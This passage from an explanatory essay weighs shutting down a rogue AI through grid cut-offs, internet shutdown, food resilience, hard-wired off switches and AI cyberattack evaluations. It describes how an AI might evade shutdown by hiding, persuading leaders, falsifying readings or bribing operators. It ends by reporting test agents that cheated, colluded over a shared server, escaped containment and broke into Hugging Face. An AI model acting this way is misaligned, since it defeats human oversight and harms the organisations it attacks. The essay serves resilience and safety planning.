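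The first use depends on the second more than it may seem. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect when they fail, so that tampering with one shuts off the system behind it. A saboteur can then cause an outage just by damaging a breaker, which is only acceptable if people can live through the outage.

### Whether leaders would give the order

If a government cut power and networks across a continent, the electric pumps that supply tap water would stop. Hospital generators would run until their diesel ran out, and refrigerated medicines would start to spoil. Shops could not take card payments, and warehouse staff would lose track of what to send where. Gruetzemacher thinks even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe, and warns that cold countries would be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter.

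Leaders would know most of this beforehand, and it would make them hesitate. Their choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let r be the chance that the alarm is real and the AI will win if nobody acts, s the chance that a shutdown stops it, L the number of people who die if the AI wins, and D the number who die from the shutdown. Ordering the shutdown saves lives on average if

r × s × L > D

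To use invented numbers, suppose a rogue AI would kill all 8 billion people and a shutdown has a 50 percent chance of stopping it. If the shutdown would kill a billion people in an unprepared world, leaders should order it only if they think the alarm is at least 25 percent likely to be real. If food stocks, hand-operated water pumps and medical supplies cut those deaths to 100 million, the threshold falls to 2.5 percent.

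In this example, the supplies change the leaders' decision only if their estimate lies between 2.5 and 25 percent. Above 25 percent, they would order the shutdown even without the supplies, which would still save 900 million lives by making a partial failure milder. Below 2.5 percent, they would not order it even with the supplies. Real leaders would probably want stronger evidence than the inequality requires, because they would certainly be blamed for deaths from the shutdown, while the AI might not have killed anyone.

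The supplies matter less against an AI that is very hard to stop. If a shutdown has a 1 percent chance of working, it is worth ordering only if it would kill fewer than 80 million people, even when everyone is sure the alarm is real. People who also count future generations would accept a higher toll.

### Three ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines an extreme case in which a dangerous AI has spread around the globe or is about to. He considers three responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks any real plan would probably need them. He told Vox that when such scenarios come up, "people throw out these wild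 options as viable possibilities".

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse is close to full strength only over a fairly small area, so covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions. Even within that area, nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may weaken it most. The power grid is more exposed. The attack might therefore hurt people more than the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that such an attack may not be a viable option.

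Burning out a grid's transformers would also be hard to undo. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, note that large power transformers currently take 12 to 24 months to make. Destroying them could therefore cause a blackout lasting years, whereas a government that only switched the grid off could at least try to switch it back on.

An internet shutdown would aim to keep a rogue AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer thinks interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic might work for a while. However, the United States would have to take control of many organisations at once, some of them abroad, and a capable AI might manage without those systems. Physically disconnecting the whole internet in time would be impossible because there are more than 1,000 places where networks meet and over 600 active or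 planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Disconnecting the busiest of these links could still slow the AI down and cut some regions off. But a shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

The third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. One kind would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while another would find and delete its copies. These tools are speculative and might also escape control. Gruetzemacher adds that the second kind would probably need to be as unrestricted as the AI it was chasing. Since neither kind cuts the AI off immediately, he would rather use them to clean up after containment.

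Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. In the inequality, s is probably low today for an AI that has already spread worldwide. This judgement is preliminary and untested. Gruetzemacher agrees with much of it, but he peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper and builds on its ideas, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

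Vermeer's analysis also shows that one kind of resilience can hinder another. The internet is hard to shut down because it has many routes between any two points. This redundancy protects people from broken cables, but it would also keep a rogue AI connected, much as backup power could keep it running in a data centre. Stocks of grain, medicine and hand pumps don't have this drawback, because an AI has no use for them.

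Knowing where the AI is running would help too. Vermeer points out that if authorities can identify specific targets, they probably have better options, such as cutting power to one group of data centres or one region. A good record of the locations of the world's powerful AI chips could spare millions of people a blackout.

### Food when industry stops

The best evidence on surviving a long shutdown concerns food. Moersdorf and colleagues modelled what would happen to four crops, which provide 57 percent of the calories people eat, if the world lost electricity and therefore most of its industry. They considered solar storms, cyberattacks and extreme pandemics, but a deliberate shutdown would affect farms in the same way if it lasted long enough.

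The study divided the world's farmland into small squares and estimated how yields depend on fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. It then modelled yields without those inputs. In the first year of this scenario, farmers still have enough diesel for their machines and a small surplus of fertiliser, but electric irrigation pumps stop at once. From the second year, they have no fuel or factory-made fertiliser.

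| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

The regions that farm most intensively lose the largest share of their harvest. Parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75 percent, while the average loss in Africa is about 26 percent.

According to Moersdorf and colleagues, the world's food reserves normally last four to seven months. If production of all food fell by the same range as the four crops, the shortfall would equal about two to four months of normal food consumption in the first year and about four to six in the second. Reserves might cover the first year but would probably run out in the second. Governments could stretch them by feeding people the grain that now goes to farm animals.

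Most countries also import food. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) puts the yields for the later years into a model of world trade, which assumes that each country's exports fall by the same percentage as its harvest. Under that assumption, most countries would lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports. For wheat, the typical loss is 20 to 30 percent, though some African and European countries would lose 40 to 60 percent.

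That makes the result a minimum. Governments would probably ban exports to feed their own people, and exporters might have no fuel to ship the grain. Jehn and colleagues leave out both problems. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport keeps working and that farmers have the seeds and hand tools they need. They say most of the factors they could not include would make things worse. An older estimate put the fall in yields at 60 percent. Both studies include researchers from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which has an interest in showing that such planning matters.

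A two-week shutdown would hardly affect how much food the world grows, unless it came at planting or harvest time. The problem would instead be getting food from warehouses to people while phones and card payments were down. Neither study models this. Distribution would probably depend on local food stocks, fuel for lorries and paper ration lists, all of which a city could prepare fairly cheaply.

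Water is more urgent than food, since people can survive for weeks without food but only for days without water. Some patients would also die within days without their medicine or machines. Gruetzemacher lists power and medical supplies among his concerns but leaves a fuller discussion to later work. He calls food the "lowest hanging fruit" because researchers have studied it much more.

### Feeding people without electricity

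If a shutdown lasted longer, much would depend on how people used the first year. Moersdorf and colleagues argue that farm machines would still run during that year, so people could use it to build wagons and tools, set up communication without the grid and learn to grow food with fewer chemicals. In their model, farmers later work with cattle, at one animal for every five hectares. Today's cattle are not bred for ploughing, and farmers who still use traditional methods would have to teach the many who have never worked with animals.

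To replace the missing fuel, people could run engines on the gas that wood gives off when heated with little air, and shipowners could fit sails to cargo ships. People could also extract protein from leaves with simple equipment. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, adds that a stockpile of critical industrial goods could supply people until they found local substitutes. According to the review, regions that already use little fertiliser and pesticide would probably keep producing about as much food as they do now.

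That does not mean every country should give up modern farming. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that organic farms may need more land for the same harvest and that smallholders can be more vulnerable to local disasters. Large food stockpiles are expensive, and building them could raise prices for people who already go hungry. Written plans, tools and a few trained people in each district cost much less.

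*It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) calls for a new discipline to plan for sudden shocks to the world's food supply and names AI among the possible causes. Gruetzemacher says no country has yet acted on the existing research, and he doubts that American plans for keeping the government running would hold up in a nationwide crisis.

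### What a delay is worth

A shutdown that doesn't defeat the AI may still delay it. The value of the delay depends on what people can do in the meantime. If each month gives them a 5 percent chance of stopping the system, the chance that they fail six months in a row is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. Six months therefore give them about a 26 percent chance of success, and a year gives them about 46 percent. If they can do nothing useful during the delay, the monthly chance is zero and the shutdown only postpones the loss.

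The chances of stopping the AI are worse if it keeps working during the delay. Suppose that each month that people fail to stop it, the AI has a 10 percent chance of permanently escaping containment. Then people have about a 21 percent chance of stopping it within six months, and about a 34 percent chance even if they keep trying indefinitely.

The shutdown itself can also lower the monthly chance of finding every copy of a rogue AI, because the search requires trusted computers, communication and electricity. If a blackout takes these away and the monthly chance drops from 5 to 1 percent, the chance over six months is only about 6 percent. A small, separate network for the searchers, with its own power and spare computers that have never been online, might therefore be worth more than another month of food.

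Every extra month of blackout also kills more people, which adds to D in the inequality. Judging by the harvest figures, the second year would probably be much worse than the first. Backup supplies slow the rise in deaths, which allows more time to search for the AI. Nobody knows how long that search would take. A month might be plenty for finding a crude system that runs in one country's data centres, but a superintelligence might use the same month better than its opponents.

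### An AI that hides, argues or comes back

The most obvious objection is that the order would come too late. Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on machines that people can identify. If it stays hidden during that time, it can spread and make itself useful, and people may then need a Class 2 shutdown when a Class 1 measure would have been enough earlier. The objection is again based on the premise that a misaligned AI does not strike until it expects to win.

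People may also take too long to realise what they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. About a week of game time passes before anyone attributes the attack to AI agents outside human control. The designers chose that interval, so it doesn't show how long a real investigation would take. But Smith and colleagues say that identifying the attacker is a key need before any response, because a rogue AI and a foreign army require very different measures.

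Some AIs may have to act before they become more powerful. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, imagines an AI that could design a more powerful successor but finds this too risky because it does not know how to make the successor share its goals. It flees instead, its developers notice, and some of them warn the public. An AI like this would be discovered while people could still switch it off. The post describes kill switches as "democratic leverage".

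The AI might also persuade leaders not to order a shutdown. It would hardly need superhuman persuasive skill, because it could truthfully say that a shutdown would kill thousands of patients within days, while the danger from the AI is still in dispute. Companies that earn money from the system could make the same argument. Good preparations weaken this argument because fewer people would die. But an AI that foresaw this could argue against funding them years earlier, when hardly anyone was paying attention.

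Automatic circuit breakers avoid the problem of persuasion because nobody has to order a shutdown, but they can trip by mistake. A breaker with a 0.1 percent daily chance of a false alarm would trip by mistake about once every three years. That might be tolerable for a single data centre, but not for a continent's electricity. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, except perhaps with extreme thresholds in case people have lost the ability to respond.

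A third worry is that the AI will return when power is restored. Gruetzemacher expects this unless people remove the AI during the shutdown, because lifting the measures would recreate the original situation. An AI that has survived one attempt to stop it may also have learned from it. Accidents are easier to handle, since it may be enough to disable the link that let the systems reinforce one another.

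One answer is to restore power first with the networks still off, then restart data centres in a limited "safe mode" while specialists check them. Another is to replace the computers and network equipment altogether. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement would give near-complete confidence that the AI is gone, but doubts anyone would do it unless the incident had come close to ending humanity.

A staged restart would also lower the death toll. With electricity, pumps can move water again, hospitals can treat patients and factories can make fertiliser, if staff can run them without a network. If a water company can't run its pumps that way, its customers will have no water until the last stage.

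### Losing the off switch without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control even without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. In their scenario, businesses and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that hold back fall behind. Companies and states have treated people fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that need fades, people lose influence over the institutions they live under. Krueger fears that this process could slowly lead to extinction.

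In Gruetzemacher's framework, this is an accidental loss of control, in which people forget the skills they need to survive, no longer control their infrastructure or cannot agree to switch the systems off. His remedy, a circuit breaker, fits this case badly because it trips when something happens too fast, and nothing here happens fast enough to trip it. Cutting the connections would not return society to normal either, because by then people would depend on them for food.

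The inequality shows how society could lose the option of a shutdown without anyone deciding to give it up, even if the switch still worked. With the same 50 percent chance of success, a shutdown that kills 10 million people is worth ordering if the danger is more than 0.25 percent likely to be real. If society comes to depend on AI so heavily that a shutdown would kill a billion people, the threshold rises to 25 percent. Above 4 billion deaths, a shutdown would not be justified even if the danger were certain.

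*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. In one pathway, AI displaces so many workers that people can no longer afford basic necessities. Off switches and grain stores don't address that. The paper suggests managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

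These forecasts may understate disruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two of them, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption. Outages, scandals and perhaps a few partial shutdowns are likely along the way. Each would show people what they can no longer do for themselves while there may still be time to relearn it.

Organisations can keep D low by maintaining manual fallbacks. A water company can keep hand-operated valves and staff who have practised using them. Grid operators can rehearse restarting the network after a total blackout, and hospitals can print patients' essential records every week. A yearly drill, in which a company runs for a day without its AI systems, would test these fallbacks and give an early measure of dependence. If last year's drill went well and this year's had to stop after two hours, that would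 suggest dependence had grown, a change that accident reports would not show.

Fallbacks cost money every year and bring in nothing, so a company that drops them can undercut one that keeps them. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes this kind of pressure, under which voluntary fallbacks would probably disappear first where competition is fiercest. Regulators could require every company to keep them. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national strategy because AI is becoming part of so many complex systems, which might appeal even to governments that want to win an AI race.

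Fallbacks keep it possible to shut AI down, but a country could pass every drill and still never do so, because its voters like what the AI provides or because its officials get their advice from it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for much more than backup systems, including international coordination, regulation and research into how people can keep their influence. Fallbacks are also of little use against a superintelligence that already has its own power stations and robots to maintain them. They help most in the years before that, when AI runs much of the economy but still needs people to keep the electricity on.

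## Hardening computer systems against a stronger attacker

An off switch is useless if the AI disables it first. Many off switches now rely partly on software, as do laboratory locks, power station controls and the safeguards around an AI company's model weights. If an AI can find flaws that no human expert would notice, fixing the ones people do notice may seem pointless.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) disputes this view, which it calls the universal exploitability premise. The premise is that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to control of something critical, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. *Option control*, a forum essay, examines a related hypothesis, that only another superintelligent agent can stop such an agent from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. If that is right,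 human defences can at best delay a superintelligence. "Option control" is meant to leave an AI no option with more than a trivial chance of ending in takeover, so that its motives would no longer matter for that danger.

### Limits that no intelligence can pass

Two RAND papers suggest that some defences could hold however clever the attacker is. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, Geist and Moon (2025) look for fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) ask whether engineers could build security on such limits. They consider limits on how quickly anyone can do certain calculations, how much information a signal can carry, and how anyone can change physical things. They offer the idea as a hypothesis for others to test and do not promise perfect protection.

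One simple example in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) is a random password that an attacker can only guess. An attacker making a billion billion guesses a second would, on average, find a random password of ten letters and digits in under half a second, but one of twenty would take about 11 billion years. The ten extra characters multiply the computing power the attacker needs by almost a billion billion. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because a random password has no pattern to discover.

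An attacker also can't send data out faster than the connection allows. If a data centre's only link to the outside carries one megabyte a second, an AI whose weights fill a terabyte would need more than 11 days to copy itself out, and somebody might notice in that time. This would have been a problem for Sable, the fictional AI that steals its own weights. But an AI can still send an email over a slow link, and *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on RAND's work, points out that an attack may need very little bandwidth.

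Programmers can also prove mathematically that a program does exactly what its specification describes. If the proof is right, not even a superintelligence can break the program directly, though it could still attack the hardware. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that every provable defence depends on a "security assumption". For a secure computer, the assumption may be that nobody can tamper with a small trusted core. For some common kinds of encryption, it is that certain mathematical problems, such as factoring a huge number, are too hard to solve.

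That second assumption could fail. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might break today's encryption unless people switch to provably secure methods. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more broadly that computational complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. The theory mostly describes how the work grows with problem size for a method that can solve every version of a problem. An attacker has to solve only the version in front of it, and it may find a shortcut or settle for an approximate answer. This is a good reason not to rely on a problem that merely looks hard, but it does not weaken the random password or the slow link, which rest on simple counting.

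### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with two people, Alice and Bob, and an AI called AIvan that tries to intercept their message. Each time Alice and Bob assume that AIvan is more capable, they add a defence. Once AIvan can find stored keys (the secret numbers that unlock encrypted messages), they move the keys offline. They also add metal shielding that blocks stray radio signals, and switch to encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad because they assume that AIvan may discover new physics.

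A one-time pad is a list of random numbers that Alice and Bob share beforehand and use only once. Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 7 and the next number on the pad is 5. She adds them to get 12, drops the tens and sends 2. Bob subtracts 5 and recovers the 7. AIvan sees only the 2, which could equally well stand for any digit from 0 to 9, so it couldn't work out the original however much it thought. The pad has to be as long as all the messages together, which makes it impractical for most Internet traffic, but it would be practical for a few short messages, such as an order to shut down a power station.

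AIvan can still try to steal the pad or persuade somebody to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion might fail or expose the AI. Defenders can make persuasion harder by splitting a secret among several people or requiring several of them to approve an action.

Suppose an AI must persuade all five key holders and has a 20 percent chance with each. Its chance of success is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, and anyone who refuses can raise the alarm. If its chance with each is 90 percent, its chance of persuading all five rises to 59 percent. Both figures assume that the five decide independently, and if one forged emergency fools them all, the extra people add almost no protection.

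The commentary on RAND's work describes an experiment in which Yudkowsky played a superintelligence trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often succeeded, but some gatekeepers held out, which suggests that a single person is a weak barrier and that several might be a better one. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that there are limits to how well any intelligence could predict a human brain. A reader on LessWrong replies that an AI could still far exceed human ability within those limits. It might do the work of 10 trillion smart people, each thinking at 100 times human speed. If it could study thousands of guards and approach the most promising, it would not need to predict any one of them perfectly.

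The commentary rates the rest of RAND's list much lower because attackers can easily go around a mathematical or physical limit. For example, the computer worm Stuxnet got into systems that had no Internet connection. Engineers call this separation an "air gap", and although it stops signals, an employee with a USB stick can still get across it. An attacker can also get past encryption or metal shielding by manipulating the people behind them.

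### An off switch without software

A physical cut-off, such as the off switch Gruetzemacher wants for large power plants, is a good test of these ideas because it can be very simple.

In many modern systems, pressing the off button only sends a message to a computer, and software then opens the circuit. An attacker who controls that computer can ignore the message and tell the operators that the power is off. In one hard-wired design, an electromagnet holds the circuit closed against a spring. The button cuts the current to the magnet, and the spring opens the circuit. Since no computer is between the button and the spring, an AI cannot stop the shutdown by changing software.

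The AI then has to try something else. It could falsify the plant's readings so that nobody sees a reason to press the button. It could bribe an operator, pay a technician to jam the spring, or secure another source of power. All these routes are slower than a hack, and most involve people who might reveal the plan.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hacking a software switch would work 95 percent of the time, while the best way around a hard-wired one would work 40 percent of the time. An AI that attacks only when its chance of victory is above 90 percent would attack in the first case and wait in the second, even though it is equally intelligent in both.

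Restarting the plant should be harder than stopping it. Gruetzemacher suggests that two people should have to prove their identity in person before the power comes back on. Stopping the plant should need only one person, because if it needed more, an AI could prevent a shutdown by winning over one of them. The drawback is that one frightened or malicious employee can cause a blackout.

A switch at one plant does not stop copies of the AI running elsewhere. Like manual fallbacks, it is also of little use once an AI has its own power supply. Gruetzemacher also warns governments not to design such protections only against human attackers, because measures that stop an ordinary hacker may be too weak to stop an advanced AI.

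### Who has the better bug-finder

Most computer systems are too complicated to replace with simple mechanical parts like a spring and a magnet, but Buterin thinks that mature cybersecurity strongly favours the defender. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and if its developers have an AI that can find them all, they can fix them before release and leave none for an attacker to find. Buterin also points to the spread of sandboxing, which isolates a program so that a flaw in it does not expose everything else.

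His evidence is weaker than his argument. He extrapolates from a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the figures come from a survey he had an AI research tool compile, and are based on the assumption of top-quality security techniques.

Much depends on whether developers or attackers have the better AI. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, of which a good AI can find the easiest 95 and a slightly better one the easiest 99. If the developers have the better AI and use it first, an attacker with the weaker one finds nothing. If the attacker has the better AI, it can find four flaws that the developers missed, and one may be enough. Buterin accepts that attackers would find many bugs if they alone had a superintelligent bug-finder. He therefore wants such tools to be openly available, although attackers could then use them on any program that its owner had not yet fixed.

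Buterin expects some flaws to survive because human intentions are complicated, so a program can meet its specification exactly and still not do what people wanted. He expects others to remain in unimportant software, because companies will prefer new features to fewer bugs. He argues that neither kind is relevant to whether an attacker can take control of "the thing keeping us alive".

The first kind seems harder to dismiss than he suggests. A specification for a hospital's computer must define who may change a patient's dose in an emergency, and an attacker can exploit a rule that is too permissive without breaking any code. A specification for a reactor's off switch can be much shorter. His argument therefore works best for small, critical systems.

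*AI 2027* describes 100 million superintelligent AI copies that think at 2,400 times human speed. Buterin also argues that if they could not write code without such flaws, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario supposes. This defence works only if somebody can make the copies write secure code instead of leaving gaps for themselves. Demski and Kokotajlo raised the same worry about sabotage with other defences. Mathematical proofs that the code meets its specification would partly address it. Finding a proof may take a superintelligence, but a small program that people wrote and understand can check it. People would still have to get the specification right and trust the hardware, and Buterin wants manufacturers to design critical chips so that others can verify them.

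### Thirty-two steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulation called "The Last Ones", in which an AI has to carry out a 32-step takeover of an ordinary company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model Anthropic released in February 2026, completed about 16 of the 32 steps on average. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a second-hand summary of the tests, puts the cost at about £65 per attempt and describes this as a sixfold improvement over 18 months. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. By May, a newer version had also finished "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an industrial control system.

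| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

AISI stresses that the improvement between April and May came from a later version of the same model, not a new release. Defenders therefore cannot rely on product announcements to learn when attacks have become easier. The April version solved 73 percent of AISI's separate expert-level hacking tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

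The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* explains that they had no active defenders or defensive software, and that setting off an alarm had no consequences for the AI. AISI described the same gaps in July. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, which covers the May results, mentions that AISI is building harder tests with active defences.

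Alarms matter a lot when an attack has many steps. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5 percent chance of alerting somebody who can stop the attack. The chance of getting through unnoticed is then 0.95³², or about 19 percent, so a defence that misses 19 steps in 20 still catches about four attacks in five. If a more skilful attacker lowers the risk to 1 percent per step, it gets through 72 percent of the time. A shorter route would also help the attacker, since an attack with only eight steps would go unnoticed about two thirds of the time at 5 percent per step.

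Alarms can also deter or prevent further attempts. With a 30 percent chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts the owners and they lock the attacker out, the chance stays at 30 percent. The tests therefore show that an unguarded network now takes little effort to attack. They are much weaker evidence of how an AI would do against a guarded network, and they provide no direct evidence about a superintelligence.

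### A head start for defenders

The same models can look for flaws on the owner's behalf. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several of them to search a test copy of the institute's research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. They found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unnoticed faulty setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is a small case, and staff from three teams worked alongside the models, but the target was closer to a real network than the simulations were.

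Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure the world's most critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. The number of flaws that owners had fixed would be better evidence of progress than the budget. Epoch AI also reports that sceptics reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. Real networks may be harder to attack than test systems, or few people with bad intentions may have tried seriously.

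A head start for defenders lasts only until others have similar models. In 2025, AISI found that models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cyber ability. By July 2026 it had found a smaller gap, although it cautions that downloadable models may not match the more recent leaps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If defenders get a model six months early and spend one month finding a flaw and another writing a patch, the owners of affected systems have four months to install the patch, and some will take longer.

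*That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports a warning from AISI and other experts that defenders have to patch everything while attackers need only one success. This is true when a system has a single barrier. Several separate barriers make an attack harder, because the attacker has to get through each one unnoticed. In ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI calls the present a "critical window to build resilience", since AI can strengthen both attackers and defenders.

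### An AI that already has the keys

None of these measures keeps out an AI that people have already given access. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that gives its author's views and not the institute's, predicts that humans will hand over control "willingly and enthusiastically". Companies connect the best AI they can afford to any system where it saves money or lives. The first AI that could threaten all of humanity will probably also be the best at most tasks, so it is likely to be running much of the economy already. If it managed the power grid, for example, it would not need to break in.

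According to the essay, competition will remove most safeguards. In its example, two investment firms use equally good AIs to trade shares. One has a team that checks every recommendation, while the other follows its AI blindly. The second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day, so it earns far more. Giving up AI also becomes harder over time. If a hospital saves 200 patients a week with AI and used to save 100 without it, switching the AI off would look like killing 100 people a week.

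One reply is to harden systems against insiders as well as outsiders. A bank lets its clerks make payments but requires a second signature for large ones. A water company could likewise let an AI set the speed of its pumps while a mechanical valve limits how much chlorine can enter the water. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* recommends giving an AI agent only the permissions it needs, separating its instructions from the data it reads, and controlling where information can flow. But the paper says it is unclear what security assumption could support a provable defence for such agents.

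*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* similarly argues that the danger of persuasion depends mainly on whether an AI can quickly turn influence over people into authority over critical systems. If one manager can give the AI control of a reactor, it needs to persuade only that manager. Requiring several people and a visit from an engineer to make the change would slow the AI down and leave more witnesses.

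These limits can be less of a burden than the trading example suggests. Checking every trade slows a firm down all day, but a fixed cap on its total losses matters only when something goes badly wrong. The chlorine valve barely affects the water company's normal operation. Competition is a more serious problem when an AI needs the dangerous permission to do its job, as when an AI that defends a network needs access to all of it. Limiting permissions also does little to stop an AI that gains power by giving good advice, like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*.

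Even a perfect cut-off needs somebody willing to use it. MIRI's essay gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the American government considered switching off the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for one minute instead. A warning about a dangerous AI would be a better reason than a tribute, but many people would dispute the warning. A cut-off for one data centre or one dangerous machine is easier to use, because its owner can act without a national debate.

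### Replacing old systems

Better designs offer no protection until they are installed, and power stations and water companies often keep equipment for decades. If a country replaced a twentieth of its old controllers each year, three quarters would still be in place after five years. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach also requires people to test defences repeatedly as AI improves. The commentary on their work raises the concern that this would take years, which would be too long if AI advances quickly.

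AI may speed up some of the work. *Takeover Not Required* notes that AI already makes it cheaper to abandon old software, because it can rebuild programs and convert old data to new formats. The essay mentions this to explain why companies will readily switch to each new AI, but the same tools could help a hospital retire an insecure database. They help less with a controller inside a pumping station, because someone has to go there and replace it by hand.

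The commentary says people probably could not harden everything an AI might use as a weapon, including self-driving cars, nuclear plants and supplies of food and water. It describes a scenario in which an AI kills 1 percent of humanity and frightens the rest into submission. Because there are so many possible targets, it makes sense to start with those that could do the most damage. The commentary suggests giving fewer people access to weapons of mass destruction and vital infrastructure, and requiring an AI to convince a longer chain of people before it can reach them.

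If such measures worked, they would protect people no matter who was running the AI. Alignment cannot do that, because an AI that obeys its owner is still dangerous if the owner is a terrorist or a hostile state, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

Paying for the work may be easier than the commentary suggests. Like an air filter, a secure controller is useful even without a takeover attempt, because it protects a water company against criminals from the first day. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls such investments "no regret". Governments would probably have to fund defences needed only against a superintelligence, such as protecting every shutdown order with a one-time pad.

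## The unauthorized AI break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI agents had broken into the computers of several real organisations without permission. (An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) Some of these organisations had defenders, unlike AISI's simulated networks, so the break-ins are a better test of the claim that resilience helps against early stages and failed attempts.

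The best-documented attack hit Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing.

### How a test became an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack inside a sealed-off environment. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and that agents given these tasks were the most likely to look for a way to cheat.

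The trouble started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed and left a note requesting it on a server that OpenAI's agents shared for downloading software. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents produced so much traffic that the server failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.

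OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board by a different method.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best count of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the message board and about 1,300 records of agents' work. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, roughly 1,200 used the board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran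 on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Early on Saturday 11 July, agents began extracting files from the company's servers, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. OpenAI writes that the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face locked them out on Monday 13 July.

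### The motive

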